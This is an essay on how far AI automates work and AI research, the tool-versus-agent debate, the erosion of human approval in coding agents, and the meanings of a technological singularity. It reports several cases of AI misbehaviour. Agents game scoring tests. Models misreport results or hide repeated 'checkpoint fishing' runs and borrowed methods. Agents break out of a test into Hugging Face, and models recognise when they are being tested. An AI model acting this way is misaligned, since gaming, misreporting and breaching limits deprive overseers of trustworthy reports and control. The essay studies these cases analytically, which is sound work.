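AI companies use their own agents more heavily than most of their customers do. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software, according to company figures cited by the Chinese blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* ("How does AI 'teach itself'?"). According to the same article, people still choose the goals, tests and budgets, and Anthropic does not consider its AI to be improving itself recursively.

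The 80% figure measures how much of the code Claude writes, not who decides what the company builds. If an engineer asks for a new feature, reads the 500 lines that Claude produces and accepts them, Claude has written all the code but the engineer has made the main decisions. The percentage would be the same if the engineer accepted the code without reading it. The figure also doesn't show how much faster the company's research has become, which METR examined in a separate report in November 2026.

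卡皮巴拉在硅谷 describes an experiment by the start-up Weco in which one AI agent rewrote another agent's code over eight days, until it performed better than a version that human engineers had been improving for two years. In systems of this kind, the agent repeatedly proposes a change, runs it, tests the result and keeps it if the score improves. A person chooses the test but doesn't approve the individual changes. The whole system depends on the choice of test, because an agent can raise its score without improving anything, and Weco's system produced some false speed gains in this way.

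### Tests on real work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tried giving its staff's work to AI. In the October 2026 round, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models each attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and experiment design. Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

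Epoch's staff graded the models' work against the standard they expect of a colleague, with 100% meaning that Epoch could safely automate the task. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this does not mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the models may have earned their points on the easier requirements. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

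One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes shows why the missing 35% matters. While running a small experiment on other models, it set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Someone who read only the report would have been misled, and would have had to examine how the experiment worked to discover the error.

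In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's general index of AI ability. Again, no model reached the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

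Epoch's tasks come from a single small organisation with high standards, so they may understate what AI can do in more routine jobs. The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of paid freelance projects, including architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with a professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects in July 2026, compared with a best result of 2.5% when the index began.

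Epoch's other test, also from October 2026, examined whether AI could invent a new method. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, chose a training method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They looked for models whose training data predated it and settled on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access, and had to invent a method that would beat a strong existing one. The agents had to think of ideas, program them, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

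Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 came close to the human method. By a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but its technique also made training much slower. After Epoch adjusted for the slowdown, the figure was 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5 made no real progress.

Both models' reports made the results look better than they were. The models had repeatedly run nearly identical experiments so that chance would eventually produce a good score, and their working notes showed that they recognised the effect. Claude Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It barely mentioned them in its final report, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its own.

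Epoch then tested newer models that had probably seen the published method during training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding that method, without saying so, but still fell short of the original. This suggests that the models had trouble both thinking of ideas and carrying out the research. But the test covered one method in one field, and the models had no human colleague to tell them when they were wasting their time. AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics this year, so they can discover new things when a proof checker can confirm the answer.

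### Goals, steps and approval today

People still set the goals in nearly all of these uses. The clearest exception came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that the agents' main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored, which nobody had asked them to do.

AI systems already choose many of the steps in both small and large jobs. A programmer who asks for a bug fix usually doesn't know which files the agent will open. So whether AI is still a tool depends mostly on whether a person approves what it does.

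AI is still a tool when a person decides what to do with a chatbot's advice or approves a coding agent's actions, as in Claude Code's normal setting. It is also a tool in Epoch's research, because the staff have to correct what the models produce.

That last case depends on AI making mistakes, and it can change quickly. Epoch removed simple chart production from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got the charts right on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. A badly drawn chart does little harm, but a company could use the same reasoning to automate decisions about refunds or job applications.

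AI is no longer a tool when an agent messages customers, updates a live website or trades with real money without a person approving each action. Anthropic's data includes agents emailing customers, releasing bug fixes to live websites and placing cryptocurrency trades, but Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real or reliably determine which actions a person had checked. An agent that monitors a computer system and reports faults scored 8.0 for autonomy, higher than the trading agents, but it is still a tool if it only raises an alarm and a person decides what to do.

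AI research falls somewhere in between. A company's researchers choose the goal and the budget, and an agent may then make hundreds of changes with only an automatic test to check them. The researchers still approve the most important step if they examine the final version before using it. But if they look only at its score, they are relying on a test that an agent can pass without doing what was intended, as Epoch and Weco both found.

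## Why tools might turn into agents, and why they might not

Companies could keep approving what their agents do, or they could gradually stop. People debated which would happen long before today's agents existed. In 2012, Karnofsky proposed that even artificial general intelligence would naturally be a tool, which shows people a plan and leaves them to carry it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012) replied for the Singularity Institute, in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, that most software already acts without anyone's approval. In 2016, the essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would always be under pressure to become agents, because agents are worth more money and learn better.

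### Karnofsky and Yudkowsky

Karnofsky's argument has three premises:

1. People use nearly all existing software as a tool, or easily could.
2. An intelligent program considers possible actions and scores them before it acts, so a programmer can leave out the instructions for acting.
3. A tool is safer than an agent. It has no aim that misleading people would serve, and people can look for mistakes in a plan before anyone follows it.

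He concluded that a tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work", though he called the second premise an intuition and was not highly confident of it. He thought that if a team built an extremely powerful agent to serve human values and switched it on, the chance of a disastrous outcome would be above 90%, even if 100 of the best-qualified people had checked the design. Complex plans usually fail without testing along the way, and a tool would let people test as they go.

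Yudkowsky attacks the first premise with counterexamples. Computers move data around in memory without their owners' approval, cars change the fuel mix without the driver's approval, and factory robots move by themselves. People overlook this software because they mostly notice the small part they interact with. In his view, programmers usually leave people out because human advice is too much trouble to get or adds too little.

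These examples show that nobody insists on approving every step a machine takes. But in most of them, as with the thermostat, an engineer decided in advance what the machine would do, so we can't infer much from them about whether people will let software make consequential choices. His other example, high-frequency trading, is better evidence.

In a comment on the reply, Karnofsky described how he would use a very powerful planning program. It would print its plan and answer questions about the likely effects. People would adjust the program until the plan looked safe, then carry out the plan by other means. Once they had done this often enough to trust the program, "more automation may be called for". His original post similarly suggested that people could stop reviewing particular kinds of data collection after those steps had proved reliable. So even the best-known defender of tools expected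 people to hand over some decisions eventually, and he disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about what should come first.

Yudkowsky replied that there might be no readable plan to print. Karnofsky had used AIXI as an example, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that no real computer could run. AIXI makes predictions by combining an enormous number of possible programs, and its designers would not know how any of those programs represented the world.

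Karnofsky later came to agree with part of this. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, written for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he helped to run, he says that modern machine learning seems to make it extremely hard to see how a program reaches its answers. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and developers reward the ones that work, and thought this method might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. He still thought the tool approach had some potential, but saw a greater risk than before that it would prove infeasible.

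### Speed and cost

Gwern's economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. If a person's review takes a share *h* of the total time, and the AI's part becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

times faster, which can never exceed 1/h. In high-frequency trading, Gwern points out, a person who caused half the delay in each decision would prevent the system from ever running more than twice as fast.

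The table applies this to an invented job in which an agent works for 50 minutes and a person then spends 10 minutes checking the result.

| Agent's speed | Agent's time | Person's time | Total | Total with no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50 minutes | 10 minutes | 60 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 5 times faster | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 50 times faster | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 11 minutes | 1 minute |

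In the first row, skipping the check saves only a sixth of the time, but by the last row it makes the job eleven times faster. The temptation to stop checking therefore grows as AI improves, even if checking never gets slower.

There were early signs of this bottleneck. In her talk *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner described an informal survey of AI researchers and engineers. Junior staff thought AI made them 10% to 150% more productive, and senior researchers 2% to 30%. Toner thought the main limit on these gains was that people still had to check everything the AI did.

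Checking is worth paying for if mistakes are expensive enough. Suppose the ten-minute check costs $10 and catches a serious mistake in one job out of a thousand. It pays for itself if such a mistake costs more than $10,000 on average. A shop might stop checking small refunds straight away, while a hospital might keep checking drug doses. But if the agent improves until the check catches a serious mistake in only one job out of 100,000, the average mistake has to cost more than $1 million. Better AI makes checking harder to justify, unless people use it for jobs where mistakes cost more.

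Legal liability affects who bears the losses when an agent causes harm. A company has a reason to keep checking its agent's work if it must compensate everyone the agent harms, but will be tempted to stop too early if it can leave the losses with its customers. The law can also require a person's approval regardless of the expense. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

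Human checks can also make results worse. In "advanced chess", people play with help from computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By the early 2000s the computers were doing most of the playing, but people still helped a lot by choosing between the suggested moves. From about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, decided more and more games. Chess is an unusually clear case, though, because everyone agrees what counts as winning. A manager who reviews an AI's choice of applicants may know things about the job that nobody told the AI.

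Asking people to approve fewer steps could remove much of the pressure. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents help scientists run computing jobs. By default, an agent can read logs and edit files in the user's own project without asking. It needs permission to write anywhere else in the user's home directory, partly because it could otherwise change the settings that restrict it. It also needs permission to submit each computing job. A scientist might therefore approve only the three most important steps out of two hundred.

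This depends on the person paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approvals are a formality, an agent has more autonomy than the company's policy states. It recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they change or reject a proposal. A company can also test reviewers by inserting a harmless proposal that contains an error and blocking it before it takes effect. If a bank found its staff approving everything within two seconds, it would know that it was no longer really making the decisions.

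### Learning by acting

Gwern's other main argument is that agents become more intelligent than tools because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a system has to find a new material's melting point, which is somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. If it receives measurements taken at random temperatures, it may need a thousand or more before two of them fall close enough on either side of the melting point. If it can choose the temperatures, it can start at 500 degrees, see whether the material melts, and keep testing the middle of the range that could still contain the melting point. Each test halves that range, so ten tests narrow it to about one degree.

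In problems like this, a learner that gets its examples at random needs a number proportional to 1/ε to reduce its error to a small amount ε, while one that can choose its examples needs a number proportional to only log(1/ε). The advantage is often smaller in real problems, which are messier, but Gwern gives many cases where choice helps. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in games between people, which made it about as good as a professional. It became better than any human by playing against itself and exploring positions that had never occurred in those games.

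He also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always do what a tool does by giving an answer and taking no other action. So it can match the tool when acting is useless and beat it when acting helps, provided it can learn which situation it is in.

This argument's weakness is that it counts almost any choice as agency, including which part of a picture a program examines first. AlphaGo played against itself without affecting anybody outside the computer. A system can learn by acting in a simulation, and its owners can then use it only for advice. Karnofsky had similarly allowed that a tool could gather data in a fixed set of safe ways and would have to recommend anything further to a person. He thought even a self-improving tool could stop after a set number of rounds and leave people with a better tool.

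Gwern has a stronger argument where a system can learn only from experiments in the outside world. These can be dangerous, which gives a person a reason to approve them, but many are also slow. If a chemical experiment takes a week, ten minutes of human review adds about 0.1% to the time. By Amdahl's law, approval seriously slows a trading system but hardly matters in a laboratory of this kind.

### The planner inside a tool

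Another argument is that a tool that gives good plans is already close to being an agent. Yudkowsky notes that a route-finding program doesn't examine every possible route, because there are too many, so it uses shortcuts to decide which ones to consider. Harder problems require very clever shortcuts. Computer scientists needed about 30 years to work out how to solve any position of a Rubik's Cube in 20 moves or fewer. A program that could make that kind of discovery by itself would need to do original research and write its own software, even if its only output was a list of moves.

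An AI's plan would also be hard to check, so a person who approved it would be taking most of it on trust. If Deep Blue, the chess computer, recommends moving a pawn, the complete explanation is a tree of billions of possible sequences of moves. An AI might recommend a stretch of DNA that makes a cancer-curing protein, and no human could confirm from the DNA that the protein would fold as predicted.

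Telling the program to explain itself doesn't fully solve this, because the program can do harm purely by choosing what to tell someone. Yudkowsky adapts an example from a reader, in which a patient asks how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible. The program answers that death is certain and near. The patient gives up and dies, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction accurate.

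*Tools want to become agents* (2014) adds that the best plan may involve the AI itself. A delivery company might ask a very capable tool AI how to cut costs with its existing resources. The AI is one of those resources, so its top recommendation could be to put itself in charge of the vans.

The company can still reject the plan. The argument shows that a good tool is easy to turn into an agent and gives a reason to distrust the tool's advice, but it doesn't show that anyone will remove the need for approval. For that, people would also need a reason to let the planner act, which again depends on money and competition.

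### Competition and choice

A company that doesn't need agents may still adopt them if its competitors do. Gwern expects anyone who relies on tools to be at a disadvantage in both business and war. He writes that the US Air Force could not hire enough pilots to oversee its drones, and he describes signs that the remaining human controllers were starting to approve decisions without really reviewing them. He says that by 2019, Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people could only audit afterwards.

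Some later writers consider it nearly settled that tools will become agents. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) hold that tools "naturally evolve toward agency". They argue that a tool can translate a text or send an email, but a company wants happier customers or a better factory, and circumstances change too often for a person to direct every step. They call the economic incentives inexorable.

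The claim that competition will eliminate tools is too strong. It holds only if delegating gives a company an advantage that remains after the losses from its agents' mistakes. Gwern himself mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm that suffered a disastrous software failure, and remarks that no profitable firm in that business could keep many people in the loop. But the same case shows how delegation can ruin a company. And if a rule requires every competitor to keep a person in charge, none of them loses business to the others by obeying it.

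In 2012, Karnofsky considered a race between teams. He wrote that a programmer who released a powerful agent to get ahead of other teams would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of "shortsighted greed", and that the right response was to stop people from doing it. This is a good argument about what people should do, but it gives no assurance that they will do it.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions whether competition has to produce a single goal-directed agent and proposes that advanced AI could instead consist of many services. Gwern lists this as an opposing view, in which AI tools for narrow fields win out commercially despite the benefits of agency. But a collection of specialised services could still make decisions without people, even if nobody has built an all-purpose agent. For example, one service could forecast demand, another order stock and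 a third pay the bills, perhaps without anyone approving the payments.

People choose how to train AI and what to let it do. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that this gives them only limited control. Engineers can't make an AI docile just by wanting it to be, according to the page, because training a system to be more effective also tends to make it more driven. As an example, it cites OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

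Even so, a company can withhold passwords and payment details from a model whose behaviour it can't fully shape. But those restrictions can fail, as they did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. An AI can then act without approval even though nobody chose to allow it. AI could stop being a tool in this way even without competitive pressure.

### Does AGI have to be an agent?

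*From AGI to ASI*, a June 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, says that AGI doesn't have to be an agent, at least in theory. The paper uses "AGI" for a system that does about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks. An AI could answer questions at a very high level without pursuing goals of its own, and the paper mentions several designs meant to keep it that way.

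They nevertheless expect the AI systems with the greatest impact to be fully autonomous agents. Human feedback is slow and expensive, both in training and when people supervise a deployed system, so there is pressure to do without it. This is largely Gwern's economic argument again, and the paper states it as a judgement and doesn't measure how strong the pressure is.

Genewein and colleagues also doubt that answering questions is as passive as it looks. In their view, a system that answers questions in a world that persists from one answer to the next is an agent whose actions are text. If its only aim is to make its future predictions more accurate, it has an incentive to make the world more predictable or to steer users towards easier questions. For example, an AI whose forecasts millions of investors follow could move the market it was forecasting. By the test of who approves a step,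 such a system is still a tool, even if most investors do whatever it recommends.

Genewein and colleagues write that countries and companies that adopt powerful technologies tend to displace those that refuse. But a serious accident could change public opinion and the law so much that some uses of AI became illegal or unprofitable. If only one country restricts AI, development may move elsewhere, and they think a worldwide agreement may be unrealistic.

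Toner's talk treats whether AI will remain a tool as one of three unresolved technical debates. She asks how the technology will develop and sets aside how society should respond. As proponents of the tool view, she cites Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as something people can and should stay in control of, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who expects AI to remain safe because people set its objectives and guardrails. She considers this view a very reasonable starting point because it described nearly all AI systems at the time and people have long experience managing technologies that work this way.

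Toner gives three reasons why AI might not remain a tool. First, developers "grow" AI by running an algorithm over data, so they don't understand its parts the way a phone maker understands a phone's. Second, some models had begun to notice when they were being tested, and tests are less useful if models behave differently during them. Third, companies have strong commercial incentives to build general systems that can carry out long, complicated tasks with little review. She thinks such systems will arrive by default if they are technically possible and nobody intervenes decisively, and that calling them tools will then make little sense.

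Only the incentives directly affect who approves an AI's decisions. An AI that nobody fully understands can still be a tool if a person has to approve its work, just as a doctor can prescribe a drug without knowing exactly how it acts. The other two reasons matter more for whether people can safely stop approving its decisions. If a model passes its tests because it recognised them as tests, a company may trust it with decisions it can't handle.

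Toner also suggests a middle position, in which AI resembles a market or a bureaucracy. Markets and bureaucracies have no minds, and they keep running when one person stops using them, but it is useful to ask what outcomes they tend to produce. This description fits the ordering, forecasting and payment services better than "tool" or "second species", the phrase some people use for the opposite extreme.

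### Coding agents as a test

Agents have spread furthest in software development, so it is the best place to see how these arguments have fared since 2024. By May 2025, according to the engineer who led the work on Claude Code, Claude had written about 80% of that product's own code. Within a year, it was writing at least that share of all Anthropic's new code. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI project that translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. A person reading for eight hours every day would have to read more than 70 lines a minute to finish that program in two weeks.

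Gwern's prediction about speed and cost has held up well for coding agents. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) explains that frequent requests for confirmation interrupt long tasks, and that several coding agents now have a mode that approves actions automatically. Experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often than beginners.

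Many of the remaining approvals provide little oversight. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of developers about seven kinds of action that an agent might ask to take. Of 203 respondents, 130 (64%) often approved at least one kind without looking closely. Developers who gave agents more autonomy in planning, software architecture or security work were also more likely to approve actions of all seven kinds without close review. The survey relies on self-reports, and "at least one kind" could mean only harmless actions such as reading a file, although the seven kinds also included reading passwords and running destructive commands.

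Programmers still limit what they hand over to agents because mistakes can do harm. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a rule for granting autonomy one type of action at a time. Once people have approved about 95% of an agent's proposals for a type of action without changing them, the agent may take that type of action without approval. Actions that nobody can undo, or that could do widespread damage, always need approval. This rule is very close to what Karnofsky had in mind in 2012. The 95% comes from one practitioner's article, and nobody has measured whether it is a good threshold. An agent that took 200 such actions a day would take about ten that a person would have changed. That is acceptable for page layout but not for customers' bank details, which is why the rule has permanent exceptions.

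Mistakes in code are usually easy to find and undo. The spread of coding agents is therefore strong evidence that people stop approving steps when errors are easy to fix, but weak evidence about what they will do in medicine or law. The same guide cites a controlled study by Chen and colleagues (2025), in which the main obstacle to wider use was that people didn't understand what the agent was doing, not that the agent lacked ability.

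The learning argument has mixed support. Coding models now learn partly by running their own programs, much as Gwern would have predicted. But they can do this on isolated computers, where their choices affect no customers. This training makes a model good at taking actions and doesn't determine whether its users will let it act unsupervised.

Developers needed only a loop, a list of permitted commands and further training to turn chatbots into agents, so Yudkowsky was right that tools and agents would have much in common internally. Karnofsky was also right that developers could choose between them, since a user can switch the same coding agent from asking permission to acting alone by changing a setting. But he was wrong to expect that people would nearly always want to be asked.

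The evidence on competition is the hardest to interpret. Rival companies have all moved towards more autonomous coding agents, but they could have done so because competition forced them to or because users found permission requests annoying. To tell which, one would need to find companies that insisted on careful human approval and see whether they lost business to those that didn't.

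## What a singularity is supposed to be

Companies could hand most of their decisions to agents without a singularity. Whether one has occurred depends on what the word means. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function becomes infinite or otherwise stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at x = 0. Writers on technology have borrowed the term for at least four different ideas.

### Von Neumann, Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

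The usual starting point is *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of the mathematician. Ulam recalls a conversation about how technology and daily life were changing faster and faster. The trend seemed to lead towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

The obituary mentions the idea in only one sentence, with no date and no reference to intelligent machines. On the next page, Ulam writes that von Neumann forecast political events by "a sort of analytic continuation", a mathematical technique for extending a function beyond the region where it is known. The technique cannot extend a function to an essential singularity, so the remark about a singularity may have meant little more than that familiar trends would no longer help predict the future.

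The statistician I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that once people had designed a good enough machine, they could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) developed the idea. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

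Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, connected von Neumann's word "singularity" with Good's machine. In a 1983 magazine piece, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he predicted a change that people could no more see past than they can see into the center of a black hole. This concerned him partly as a writer, because he could no longer write a realistic story set in the far future if greater intelligences were going to arrive first. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) defines the singularity as the stage at which "our models must be discarded" because they no longer describe the world.

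Vinge thought superhuman intelligence could come from AI, large computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. He considered it essential to a singularity, because without it people would just have more technology than they could absorb. He also objected to calling Good's machine humankind's "tool", arguing that it would be no more our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. But he did not treat the future as completely unknowable, and later in the same essay he guessed that superhuman minds would exchange information much faster than speech allows and could copy and merge parts of themselves.

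The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the term with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, and followed it with *The Singularity Is Nearer* in 2024. As Fisher and Severini (2025) explain in *Making AI Inevitable*, he argues that a single technology improves exponentially for a while and then levels off, in an S-shaped curve. By then another technology with a steeper curve has usually taken over, so progress as a whole continues exponentially. Kurzweil calls this the law of accelerating returns and traces it back to the formation of the universe. He expects it to lead to a merger of human and machine intelligence, which he calls the Singularity, whereas in Good's version the machines leave people far behind.

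Extending a curve like this can produce badly wrong predictions. Fisher and Severini describe how, in 1904, the historian Henry Adams worked out a "law of acceleration" from the growth of coal extraction. He later applied it to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

### Nine meanings and how to test them

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of the term found in the literature. For each kind of singularity, the last column of the table gives an observation that would show it had happened.

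| Meaning | What happens | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and society changes with it | Steady or rising percentage growth in many technologies over several decades |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of technology | Engineers finish each generation of a product sooner because they have the last one |
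| Intelligence explosion | Intelligent systems make more intelligent ones, in a strong feedback loop | AI systems do the research, and equal improvements take less and less time |
| Superintelligence | Someone creates an intelligence greater than any human's | AI beats the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Prediction horizon | People can no longer foresee what comes next | Forecasts that used to be reliable become no better than guesses |
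| Phase transition | A new form of organisation replaces the old one | Artificial or part-artificial minds take over the running of society |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings bigger gains and more instability | A crisis ends one pattern of growth and a different one follows |
| Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down | Yearly gains reach a peak and then fall for good |
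| Infinite progress | The rate of progress becomes infinite at a definite time | Nothing, since nobody could measure an infinite rate |

Sandberg notes that few people, if any, consider the last one plausible. At the other extreme, computer chips have improved exponentially for decades, and engineers have long used computers to design new ones. If that counts as a singularity, it began before most of today's AI researchers were born.

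Some meanings nearly contradict each other. Under "accelerating change", the singularity is growth that keeps getting faster, but under "inflexion point" it is the moment when growth begins to slow. The two are hard to tell apart in advance, because the first half of an S-shaped curve looks much like an exponential one. Sandberg gives the example of Theodore Modis, who collected major turning points in the history of the universe and found that they fitted an S-shaped curve, with the present about halfway along. Kurzweil plotted the same data and concluded that the rate of major change was doubling every decade. The data were weak, since people know more about recent events and may find them more dramatic.

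A prediction horizon depends on who is predicting. A statistics office could track the accuracy of its five-year forecasts of, say, employment and electricity use, and watch for a collapse. But a war or a bad model could cause the same collapse. Vinge suggested some earlier signs: automation would spread to increasingly high-level jobs, and radical ideas would become commonplace faster. Skilled work would also be automated if AI were only a normal technology, so that sign is weak evidence on its own. Vinge also thought a singularity might never come if hardware stopped improving.

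Superintelligence does not require accelerating progress. Sandberg describes a simple model, based on a sketch by Yudkowsky, in which machine intelligence starts very low and rises by the same amount every year. People pay little attention to differences between systems far below them, but notice small differences near their own level. Machines would therefore seem to make no progress for decades and then pass through the human range in a few years, which an observer could easily mistake for an intelligence explosion.

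Kurzweil's merger of humans with AI has no clear threshold. Vinge wrote in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good computer could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test, and he counted such partnerships as a form of intelligence amplification. Someone who consults an AI about every decision today is closer to a merger, and surgeons could one day implant a connection to the AI in the brain. Researchers could agree that each of these steps had happened and still disagree about which one was the merger.

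### Chalmers's argument in premises

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the case for a singularity most carefully. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses the word for Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite. He distinguishes three levels of artificial intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is:

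1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Every step of the argument has the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to make other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a ban on the research could be a defeater. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Even if the argument is sound, it supports only claim 1 of the common view and gives no reason to expect a singularity within fifteen years.

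Chalmers offers two main reasons for the first premise. The brain seems to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. The second premise depends on how people first make AI. Ordinary human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't produce geniuses. With a computer program, though, the makers can usually improve the learning algorithm or train it for longer.

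The third premise depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers this the most promising place to attack the argument. If a 10% gain in intelligence allows only a 5% gain in the next generation, 2.5% in the one after that, and so on, then even infinitely many generations would produce a system only about 21% more intelligent than the original. The thesis would also fail if a more intelligent system were not a better designer.

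Many people doubt that intelligence is a single quantity, so Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't assume it is. This version requires only one ability that improves itself and is linked to others that people care about. Programming is a candidate, since a better programmer can write a better programming system. Whether science, diplomacy or wisdom would improve along with it is a separate question in each case. Current AI systems are much stronger at work a computer can check than at work that calls for judgement, so an explosion in programming ability might come with much smaller gains in some other important abilities.

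Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that the idea of a singularity depends on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth that Chalmers and Bostrom fail to defend.

### Growth that becomes infinite

Let A be the level of technology, starting at 1, and let t be the time in years. If technology grows in proportion to its current level, then

dA/dt = 0.1A, which gives A = e^(0.1t)

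This is ordinary exponential growth, and it doubles A about every seven years. A becomes enormous but is finite on every date. Now suppose growth depends on the square of the level:

dA/dt = 0.1A², which gives A = 10/(10 − t)

| Time in years | Exponential growth | Growth with A² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.72 | Infinite |

For the first five years the curves are close together. But on the second curve, the first doubling takes 5 years, the next 2.5, the next 1.25, and so on. There are infinitely many doublings, and together they take exactly ten years.

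Sandberg gives a general form, dA/dt = gA^φ, where g is a constant. A reaches infinity in a finite time whenever φ is greater than 1. With g = 0.1 and a starting level of 1, that time is 10/(φ − 1) years, which is ten years if φ is 2, twenty if it is 1.5, and a hundred if it is 1.1. A date forecast from such a curve depends heavily on φ, which is very hard to measure.

World population once seemed to follow such a curve. According to Sandberg, several researchers found that the equation N = C/(T − t) fitted historical population well, with the population N becoming infinite at time T. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published the most famous version in 1960 and calculated that T was Friday 13 November 2026. Growth fell below the curve after about 1970, and the world had a little over 8 billion people on that date last month.

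Economists usually avoid equations with φ above 1, on the grounds that infinite knowledge is impossible. Sandberg thinks this is too strict. The equations of gravity also give infinite values in some places, and physicists conclude only that the theory stops applying there. A growth model could likewise be accurate for decades and fail only near the end. Kurzweil thought an exponent above 1 was hard to justify. He preferred a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially, which becomes extremely steep but never infinite.

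Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model offers one reason AI might produce this kind of growth. The model starts when machines reach roughly human ability at research. People buy more machine researchers every year, and the more researchers there are, the faster the price of computing falls. Sandberg calculates the outcome if that price initially halves every four years. If the first year's spending rate is enough to add machines equal to the whole human research community, the model reaches infinity in between four and five years. If it is enough for only 1% of that, the model takes about 21 years, so spending a hundredth as much makes the process take less than five times as long.

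### How fast AI could improve itself

Solomonoff's model needs a growing supply of computers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) asks whether better software alone could make AI improve explosively on a fixed number of chips. Better software lets the same chips do more research, but the easiest improvements are made first, so each one takes more research than the last.

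The number r measures the balance. It is how many times software quality doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Quality doubles when the same chips can do twice as much useful thinking. If r is 2, doubling the total research doubles quality twice, so one doubling of quality requires about 1.41 times the previous total. In general, each doubling requires 2^(1/r) times the previous total, and the new research needed for each doubling grows by the same factor.

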